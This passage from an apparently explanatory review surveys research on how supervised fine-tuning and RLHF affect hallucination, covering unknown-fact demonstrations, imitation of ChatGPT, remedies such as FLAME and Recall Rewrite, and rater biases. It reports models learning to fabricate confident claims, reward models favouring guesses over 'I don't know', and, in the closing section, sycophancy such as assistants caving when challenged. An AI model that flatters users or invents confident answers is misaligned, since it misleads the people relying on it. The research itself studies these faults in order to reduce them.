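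$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here b is a constant that depends on the model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The curve can't continue past 100%, but performance did not level off after a few examples, contrary to what the superficial alignment hypothesis would suggest.

The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes in mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting mistakes fell sharply after 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the number of examples grew.

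A comparison using Llama 3 8B shows how far a judge's preferences can diverge from correctness. One copy was trained on LIMA's general demonstrations and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. On a test of school mathematics, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the comparison instructions from LIMA, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%. This is a serious problem for any claim about correctness based on a judge's preferences.

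Raghavendra and colleagues then tested Llama 3 8B on new facts, using 100 news events from after its knowledge cutoff. They wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each event. The direct question might ask which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the two-step question might ask who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version already tuned on multi-step questions, and supplied the events either through further tuning or in the prompt.

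| How the model received the events | Base: direct | Base: two-step | Tuned: direct | Tuned: two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| Further tuning | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| In the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

The direct scores after further tuning mostly measure memorisation, since the models had trained on those same questions. The two-step scores are more informative, and the model with earlier practice did much better on them. It also did better with the events in the prompt, where it had nothing to memorise. The base model answered only 49% of the direct questions correctly even with the relevant event in the prompt, which means many of its failures had little to do with missing facts. The tuned model, however, scored 32% before it received any events, which is odd if it lacked the facts. It may have guessed well, or some of the events may not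 have been new to it.

### What each side can claim

Later work supports a position between the two. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to isolate the superficial part of tuning and add only that part to a base model. That part accounted for much of tuning's effect, especially on safety and toxic language. The researchers link the rest to reasoning and understanding of context.

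Part of the dispute comes from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a measurement. They ask how long the shortest program would have to be to reach a given score on a task, if the program can use a model for free:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

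T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's parameters, and P_θ a program with access to those parameters. The program might contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters, all of which count towards its length. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers search for short programs that reach the target score. The length of each one they find is an upper limit on the minimum.

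They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following on the SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 models. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some tasks. Base models could also reach strong results, but their best performance typically required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs achieved the same performance. On this view, the ability is largely present in the base model, as Zhou and colleagues claimed, but can be hard to reach. That would explain why Raghavendra and colleagues saw steady gains from more examples.

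A small program may still contain new facts. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits to store, so 151 kilobytes could hold some 140,000 birthdays for people on an agreed list. The size of the change therefore doesn't show whether tuning taught the model style or facts. Even so, the view that SFT mainly draws out existing abilities remains dominant, according to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

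### Copying a better model

Demonstrations from a stronger model offer a good test of whether a model can learn the style of good answers without becoming more correct. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers. Their main dataset contained about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, plus ChatGPT answers from two other public sources. About 70 crowd workers then compared the tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best tuned model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

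Tests with known answers gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge where ChatGPT scored 31, broad imitation made LLaMA worse:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The imitation models also failed to improve on tests of general knowledge, coding and mathematics. More imitation data didn't help, but a larger base model did. Their style, however, moved steadily closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before tuning and 81% after the most training. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers to have an authoritative tone before tuning and 98% afterwards. In one example, the imitation model explained the difference between two machine-learning methods in a neat list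 much like ChatGPT's, but the explanation was completely wrong.

Some of the drop on Natural Questions may come from format, because answers are scored by exact match and a chatty answer can be marked wrong even when it is correct. The gains in the last row are also hard to interpret, because training on about 6,000 examples of similar questions might have taught LLaMA some facts, or just taught it to give short answers in the right form. The researchers suggest that crowd workers rated the broad imitation models highly because people without expertise or much time can easily mistake a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one.

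The study used models from 2023 and earlier, and today's base models contain far more knowledge than the first LLaMA. Yet the Olmo 3 experiment from 2025 had a similar result, in which further SFT on a larger model's answers made the smaller model worse. Imitating a stronger model can evidently still hurt a smaller one, at least when the smaller one is already well trained.

### Borrowed phrases and long answers

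Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, compared two ways of training on demonstrations. Full fine-tuning adjusts all or most of the model's parameters. LoRA approximates those changes with far fewer trainable numbers, so it leaves the model closer to its original state. The researchers tuned Llama 2, Mistral and Phi-1.5 models on datasets ranging from 1,000 to 326,000 examples, then had GPT-4 Turbo and human experts assess the models' answers.

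LoRA mostly changed how sentences began and left the rest close to what the base model would have written. Training with LoRA on 52 or even 326 times as much data didn't significantly change the quality of answers, including their factuality. Full fine-tuning changed words throughout the answer, but this didn't make the answers more accurate. A model tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples scored higher for factuality than one fully tuned on 326,000.

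The researchers traced many of the errors to the demonstrations. When asked about the longest and shortest words in English, one fully tuned model used material from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Experts judged that 87% of 1,000 hallucinated phrases from fully tuned models came from related training examples, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models. A match can be a coincidence, so finding a similar passage in the training data is weaker evidence than removing the passage and training again, but the difference between full tuning and LoRA is large.

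LIMA's long, detailed answers also taught models to write at length even about subjects on which they had little information. Some answers began correctly and then added made-up details to fill the space. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's answers and tuned a model on the result. The new model went into less depth but hallucinated less, and it scored higher for both factuality and helpfulness.

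Other evidence seems to favour long answers. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that picking the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets consistently beat more careful selection methods, including LIMA's. However, their judges were GPT-4 and PaLM-2, and the mathematics comparison above shows that a model judge's preferences can be a very poor guide to accuracy.

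Ghosh and colleagues studied only single replies to general requests and did not test DPO or RLHF. Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 7B, which had gone through RLHF, outscored every model they tuned, so their results don't set a limit on what full post-training can achieve. They also found cases where a longer, more detailed answer was accurate because the model knew the subject well. The best length for a demonstration therefore depends on what the model already knows, and unfamiliar facts in a demonstration may do harm regardless of its length.

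## When the demonstrations contain facts the model does not know

A demonstration might ask for someone's birthday and give the correct date. If the base model can recall that date, the example teaches it to answer birthday questions with what it recalls. If it can't, training can lower the loss by making the model memorise that date, which doesn't help with any other question. Training can also lower the loss by making the model more likely to give a date whenever it is asked for a birthday, which later leads it to invent birthdays.

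John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, made this argument in a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023, which became the Berkeley News podcast episode *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The technology news site The Decoder gives his examples. Schulman described a model's stored facts as a graph and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off it. A demonstration that gives the genre of Star Wars as sci-fi teaches the model to report a fact it already has. A demonstration that names the spin-off film about Han Solo as "Solo" does the same if the film is in the graph, but if the film is missing, it teaches the model to answer without knowing.

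Annotators can hardly avoid the problem, because they can't see which facts the model has stored. Even LIMA, a carefully made dataset, has an answer that supports a statement about brain cells with the reference "(Klämbt, 2009)". Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* that a model is unlikely to have learned anything so obscure. But it can learn from the example that good answers contain references of this kind.

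Training on a larger model's answers carries the same risk. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more. LLaMA's factual scores dropped after it was trained to imitate ChatGPT broadly, which fits his prediction, although answer format may explain part of the drop.

### Sorting facts by what the model can recall

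In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on short questions made from Wikidata, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is. They first checked which answers their base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could recall. They asked it each question in ten prompts with different solved examples. For each prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, a total of 170 answers per question.

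| Category | Most likely answer | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | always right | – | 24% |
| Maybe known | sometimes right | – | 23% |
| Weakly known | never right | sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% |

The researchers then tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions not in the training data. Answering them required facts learned before the tuning, so the researchers treated lower accuracy as a sign of more hallucination.

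The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. Up to then the unknown examples did almost no harm, and deleting them barely changed the result. The damage came with further training, up to 50 passes, by which time the model could reproduce every example. A simple formula fitted the results well:

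$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

|D| is the size of the dataset, and each N is the number of examples of that kind the model has learned so far. Learning unknown facts equal to a tenth of the dataset lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, slightly more than learning the same number of known facts raises it. The pattern also held, more weakly, for types of question that were missing from the training data. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model worse at answering questions about who founded a company.

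Datasets drawn from a single category make the damage easier to see:

| Training facts | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, best point | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

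After 50 passes over unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered barely more than half of the questions it had always got right before tuning. The best overall result in the table came from training on facts the model recalled some of the time, rather than only on facts it was sure of, because this improved its answers to other questions it half remembered.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", which prevented the decline in accuracy on the questions the model still answered. They tested only one model and trained it only on questions with one-line answers. They also made 50 passes over the data, which few developers would do, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm unknown facts do in ordinary tuning.

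### Guessing or forgetting

The habit of guessing that Schulman describes probably doesn't fully explain the collapse on well-known facts, because a model that only guessed more should still recall what it knew.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, attribute the collapse to forgetting. They argue that storing new facts interferes with old ones. In their experiment, accuracy on held-out facts rose to 93% within one or two passes through the training data, as the model picked up the question-and-answer format. It then fell by about 15 points while the model learned new facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. When they left the new facts out, accuracy stayed stable.

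Other evidence supports the habit explanation. Gekhman and colleagues report that Kang and colleagues found a tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions to be much like the responses in its training data to questions that were unfamiliar during training. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also reports evidence that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. The explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Kaplan and colleagues limit how much training can disturb stored facts, while the researchers in the rest of this section change the demonstrations.

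A fact that seems unknown to a model may be one it has stored but can't retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the tested facts when answering directly, but only 11% to 12% when they could reason first. The paper attributes more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to failed recall of facts it had stored. Tuning on facts a model recalls poorly may be nearly as harmful as tuning on facts it doesn't know, since weakly known facts, which PaLM 2-S could produce only occasionally, also did damage in long training.

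### More accurate biographies, less accurate models

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied biographies rather than one-line answers. They scored the biographies with FActScore, which breaks a text into single claims and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports. To get accurate training examples, they gave the base Llama 2 7B retrieved documents to use while it wrote. They then trained one copy of the same base model on these biographies and another on biographies it had written without documents. After training, both copies had to write without documents.

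| Model and training | FActScore | Right claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, unaided | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on unaided biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, both answers unaided, more factual one preferred | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
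| DPO, answer written with documents preferred to unaided one | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

SFT on the more accurate biographies produced the less accurate model, though only by about two points. The gap was far larger with DPO, which Lin, Gao and colleagues used as their reinforcement stage. Each preference pair rewarded details from documents that the model would no longer have. The model still learned to supply more details, and most of them were wrong.

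The full method, also called FLAME, handles general instructions. In the SFT stage, it keeps human answers for requests such as writing a story and uses the base model's answers for requests that call for facts. With Llama 2 70B, this raised the biography score from 44.7 for ordinary SFT to 49.5. Wrong claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, while correct claims fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. Of the two other sets of factual prompts, one showed a smaller gain and the other showed none.

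In the reinforcement stage, ordinary DPO, with pairs chosen for how well they followed instructions, made the answers longer and lowered the score further, from 44.7 to 42.3. FLAME added pairs chosen for factual accuracy and finished at 47.9, with no loss in instruction following. This recovered only part of what was lost in tuning, since the base model had scored 53.1 when shown just five example biographies.

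### Removing the unfamiliar claims

A model's own answers contain its own errors, so Wu and colleagues kept the human answers and removed only the claims that the base model seemed unsure of. Their method, UNIT-Cut, looks at each word of a claim and the alternatives the model considered in its place. It asks how much of the probability went to words that preserve the meaning:

$$\text{CCP}(x) = \frac{\text{probability of words with the same meaning}}{\text{probability of words with the same or a contradictory meaning}}$$

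Suppose a demonstration contains the claim that someone was born in March, and the base model gives "March" a probability of 0.3, the other months 0.6 in total, and unrelated words 0.1. Leaving out the unrelated words, the value for "March" is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. The claim's uncertainty is one minus the product of the values for all its words. Wu and colleagues removed the most uncertain quarter of claims and had another language model rewrite what was left.

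They tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B for three passes on LFRQA, a set of human-written answers in specialist fields, with and without LIMA. Cutting raised the share of true claims in every combination they tried. With all of LFRQA, the share in biographies rose from about 50% to 71% for Llama and from 50% to 54% for Qwen. These gains after three passes seem to conflict with the finding that unknown facts are harmless early in training. Long answers contain many more claims per example, which may partly explain the difference.

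Cutting could also make answers less helpful. GPT-4o judged which of two answers was more informative, with instructions to ignore whether they were true. Llama's score for biographies, already low at 15.6, dropped to 10.0. Qwen lost informativeness in some combinations and gained it in others. Llama, the smaller model, had more to gain from cutting but also lost informativeness more consistently.

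A second version, UNIT-Ref, keeps the full answer and adds a list of the claims the model is unsure of. Its answers were about as informative and truthful as those from ordinary tuning, but the lists were poor at separating false claims from true ones. Their accuracy was 50.5% to 55.4%, where chance is 50%.

### Testing each claim on the base model

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared these remedies under one set-up and added two of their own. They tuned Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. One new method, Evidence Rewrite, has the base model write an answer, checks each claim against Wikipedia and keeps those with support. The other, Recall Rewrite, starts from the human answer and asks whether the base model can recall what it contains:

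1. GPT-5 mini splits the answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions.
2. It writes five differently worded questions about each remaining claim, and the base model answers each question twice.
3. GPT-5 mini labels each of the ten answers as supporting the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.
4. The claim stays if at least two of the five questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one.
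5. GPT-5 mini rewrites the answer without the rejected claims. If too little is left, it writes a refusal on the grounds of insufficient information.

One demonstration correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model answered all ten times with 27%, dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the method removed the sentence. Another demonstration identified a lyric as part of "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles. The base model credited it to U2 all ten times, so the method replaced the whole answer with a refusal. In total, the method rejected 21% of the claims that needed stored knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals.

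The test also makes mistakes. One claim stated that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine of its ten answers but named the wrong city in response to three questions, so the test rejected the claim. Nearly a fifth of the rejected claims had no contradicting answer.

### What the biography scores mean

The tuned models then wrote biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. The numbers of unsupported claims below are calculated from the other two columns:

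| Training | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported share | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME (SFT stage) | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT-Cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

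Recall Rewrite's headline score of 76.4 looks more than twice as good as ordinary SFT's 34.1. But this version of FActScore averages over people and counts a refusal as 100% correct. Taking out the 252 refusals leaves

$$\frac{500 \times 76.4 - 252 \times 100}{248} \approx 52$$

for the biographies the model actually wrote. (The 56.2% in the table is higher because it pools all the claims, so longer biographies count for more.) Even 52 flatters the method a little. Becker and colleagues found that the refusals fell almost entirely on people about whom the ordinary model hallucinated, so the remaining 248 were easier subjects.

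Recall Rewrite still removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, though it also removed half of the supported ones. UNIT-Cut removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. If a true claim earns one point and a false one loses c points, Recall Rewrite scores higher than UNIT-Cut when c exceeds about 0.6.

FLAME's SFT stage did not help the 4-billion-parameter model, although it had helped Llama 2 70B. The smaller model makes more mistakes in its own answers, so training it on those answers may reinforce the mistakes.

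Refusals mattered less on WildHalu, a test on 500 varied subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. With Recall Rewrite, the model refused 55 times, and the supported share rose from 76.6% to 84.2%. Its FActScore was 84.1, or about 82 without the refusals, compared with 74 for ordinary SFT.

### Whether the unknown claims are the cause

The methods in this comparison differ in several ways, including how long their demonstrations are and how many are refusals. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment in which they kept the prompts, the number of answers (1,777) and the number of refusals (302) the same. They varied only how many of the factual claims left in the answers were known to the base model.

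| Known share of factual claims | Refusals (biographies) | Supported claims (biographies) | Supported share (biographies) | Supported share (WildHalu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

This is good evidence that unknown claims in realistic instruction data cause harm after only five passes through the data. All three models trained on the same number of refusals, yet one declined to write 214 biographies and another declined 4. A plausible reason is that the unknown claims counteract the refusals, because some examples train the model to refuse when it doesn't know something and others train it to answer confidently.

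However, raising the share of unknown data from half to all did almost no further harm, whereas PaLM 2-S got steadily worse as it learned more unknown facts. Answer length also varied, from 16.5 claims per answer in the fully known data to 12.6 in the fully unknown data. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset.

Unknown claims also explain only part of Recall Rewrite's results. When Becker and colleagues cut the refusals in its training data from 302 to 100, the model declined 66 biographies instead of 252, and its supported share fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, just below UNIT-Cut's. Much of the method's advantage on biographies therefore depends on the examples of refusing, and developers can also train refusal directly.

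### What the remedy costs

The model tuned with Recall Rewrite declined some questions about well-known subjects, and it refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, most of them requests for creative writing. Its average over four general tests, including coding and mathematics, fell only slightly, from 69.8 to 68.9.

The procedure required $44 of GPT-5 mini calls and some 400,000 short answers from the base model. At the same rate, processing the 2.2 million SFT examples behind Olmo 3 Instruct would cost about $28,000, and a developer would have to repeat the work for each new base model. Becker and colleagues consider the procedure too expensive for large datasets and call for cheaper approximations. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta has already applied the general idea to Llama 3, matching its tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

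Nobody has shown how much Recall Rewrite adds to full post-training. On Olmo 3 7B, it raised the share of claims in biographies that were supported from 37.3% to 47.3%. The official Olmo model, after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on other data, reached 51.8% and made more supported claims, though it did worse than Recall Rewrite on WildHalu. Becker and colleagues did not combine the two approaches. They also trained only on English opening messages, with models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, and measured factuality only on descriptions of one person or thing. The method remains untested on long conversations, other languages, specialist fields and answers that depend on chains of reasoning.

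## Training on human ratings: when raters reward truth and when they do not

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes candidate answers and a rater says which is better. The rater only has to recognise the right answer, whereas someone writing a demonstration has to supply it. Raters also see the false claims the model makes up and can mark them down, which helps correctness. But the ratings are RLHF's only check on whether answers are true, so if a rater mistakes a false answer for a true one, training treats it as a good answer.

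### From rankings to a reward

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36 comparisons.

The reward model starts as a language model. Developers replace the last layer, which gives a probability for every token, with one that gives a single number, the reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, then turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

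$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards mean a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters θ to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

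Here y_w is the answer the rater preferred, y_l is the other one, and D is the set of comparisons.

This formula has no term for truth, so the reward model learns to give false answers a low reward only if raters marked them down and it can detect what those answers had in common. Obscure facts are a particular problem. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for every model they trained, because training a larger one was unstable. Their largest language model had 175 billion parameters and had probably stored many facts that its reward model had not.

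Raters also disagree. Pairs of contractors who supplied the training data made the same choice about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater. The reward model predicted the choices of raters whose data it had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6%.

### Training against the reward

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full objective for InstructGPT was to maximise

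$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

where π_φ is the model in training and π_SFT is the SFT model from which it started. The first term is the reward. The second is a penalty for drifting, which grows as the model gives an answer more probability than the SFT model did. Without it, the model could wander into strange text that happens to fool the reward model. The last term keeps the model practising ordinary text prediction, which Ouyang and colleagues added because RLHF had lowered scores on several standard tests.

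They set β, the strength of the penalty, to 0.02. Raters gave poor marks both to models trained with β at 0, which drifted freely, and to models trained with β at 2, which could hardly change.

The penalty holds the model close to its SFT version, which makes false statements of its own. It also resists a consistent reward less than one might expect. Leaving out the last term, the model that maximises the objective is

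$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose raters prefer one kind of answer to another 55% of the time. The reward gap is then about 0.2, and with β at 0.02 the optimal model multiplies the odds of the preferred kind by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Real training stops far short of this optimum, but the formula shows how training can greatly amplify a slight preference among raters.

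### A guess against "I don't know"

A hypothetical example shows how imperfect checking affects ratings. A user asks a model where a little-known scientist studied. The model can give its best guess, which has a 30% chance of being right, or answer "I don't know". Raters prefer a right answer to "I don't know". They also prefer a false answer to "I don't know" unless they notice that it is false, which they do 40% of the time.

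Raters prefer the guess when it is right (0.3) or when it is false and they don't notice (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42). They therefore prefer it in 72% of comparisons, although it is false 70% of the time. The corresponding Bradley–Terry gap is log(0.72/0.28), or about 0.94, in favour of guessing.

Better checking shrinks the gap and eventually reverses it:

| False answers that raters catch | Comparisons the guess wins | Reward gap in favour of guessing |
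|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% | 1.82 |
| 40% | 72% | 0.94 |
| 60% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 71% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 37% | −0.53 |
| 100% | 30% | −0.85 |

If a guess is right with probability p and raters catch a share q of false answers, they prefer the guess to "I don't know" 1 − (1 − p)q of the time. "I don't know" earns the higher reward only if raters catch more than 1/(2(1 − p)) of false answers. For a guess with a 10% chance of being right, that threshold is 56%. For a guess with a 50% chance, the two answers tie even if raters catch every false answer.

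A reward model could recognise false answers and still learn to favour them. If raters catch 40% of false answers, they prefer a false answer to "I don't know" 60% of the time, so the reward model learns to score the false answer about 0.41 higher.

Comparisons also don't record how bad a mistake is. With perfect raters, a guess is favored over declining to answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, as if a false answer were exactly as bad as a right one is good. A developer who wants more caution has to ask for it in the raters' instructions.

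### InstructGPT as the early case

InstructGPT was the first well-documented test of whether this procedure makes a general assistant more truthful. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes RLHF as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since the training used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the 175-billion-parameter models on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, and used two automatic judges to score the answers, one for truth and one for informativeness. They tried two prompts. One gave a few solved examples, and the other added an instruction to ignore common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

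| Prompt and measure | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only: true | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| Examples only: true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| With instruction: true | 43.8% | 85.2% | 61.0% |
| With instruction: true and informative | 24.2% | 20.6% | 31.5% |

With the plain prompt, SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers, but almost all of the increase came from answers that gave no information. RLHF produced the answers that were both true and informative. Telling the model to be careful removed more than half of those answers, so the improvement depended heavily on the prompt.

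Human judges found a smaller gain. In OpenAI's published charts, 22% of GPT-3's answers were truthful and informative, compared with 21% for the SFT model and 41% for InstructGPT. The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Both the automatic and human scores indicate that the improvement at larger sizes came from the ratings, not the demonstrations.

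The order changes on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising, in which the answer should use only the text supplied. According to the same charts, GPT-3 invented content in 41% of its answers, the SFT model in 8% and InstructGPT in 17%. (The paper gives 21% for InstructGPT and pools models of different sizes for this measure.) RLHF therefore kept most of the gain over GPT-3 but roughly doubled the rate of invention compared with SFT alone. It is surprising that ratings fail here, because the rater can see the source text and doesn't need outside knowledge.

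One possible reason is that the contractors had instructions to put helpfulness first when they compared answers for training. Another possible reason is that the demonstrations contractors wrote for their own prompts averaged only 38 tokens, and a model that has learned to write briefly has fewer chances to invent something. Nobody ran an experiment to separate the two explanations.

Even under the stricter guidelines for the final evaluation, raters were to choose a much more helpful answer over a slightly more truthful one when the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law.

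The instructions to raters could also have the opposite effect. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward humility about what is known, and they suspect this is why InstructGPT hedged so much over the cannonball and the pumpkin. Raters can evidently teach a model to sound uncertain, but not necessarily about the questions it is likely to get wrong, and RLHF often makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy.

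### What raters notice

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured which faults lower a rating. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four tuned models and the rest taken from the reference texts in the source datasets. One group of crowd workers marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, going off topic or stating something false. A different group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5 by their own standards.

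Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating more than any other fault. False statements and misrepresentations of the material in the prompt also lowered it, but by much less. A model trained on such ratings would therefore be penalized less for inventing an answer than for declining to give one.

Part of the reason is that false statements are harder to spot. Workers' agreement was 0.94 on whether a model had refused and 0.64 on whether it had said something false, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their general impression of an answer also affected which errors they reported. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an answer written for a different prompt, the workers rightly called it irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in it, despite instructions to judge facts separately from the request.

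A second experiment tested whether a confident tone hides errors. The researchers gave models a hidden instruction to write either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty, and collected ratings of 1,500 answers. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Overall, crowd workers missed factual errors, more of them in the assertive answers and fewer in the cautious ones. The workers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

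Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall ratings, at 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings, since good answers may simply sound more assertive. The check on errors is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the tone, though they knew the hypothesis when they marked the examples.

There is less evidence that RLHF passes this bias on to models. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which was trained on preference scores by a different method. The two models also differ in size, developer and training data, and Hosking and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

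### Agreeing with the user

Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, even when it is inaccurate. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that RLHF made a model more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All five praised a text more when the user claimed to have written it, gave up correct answers when challenged, leaned towards answers the user hinted at, and repeated the user's mistakes. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

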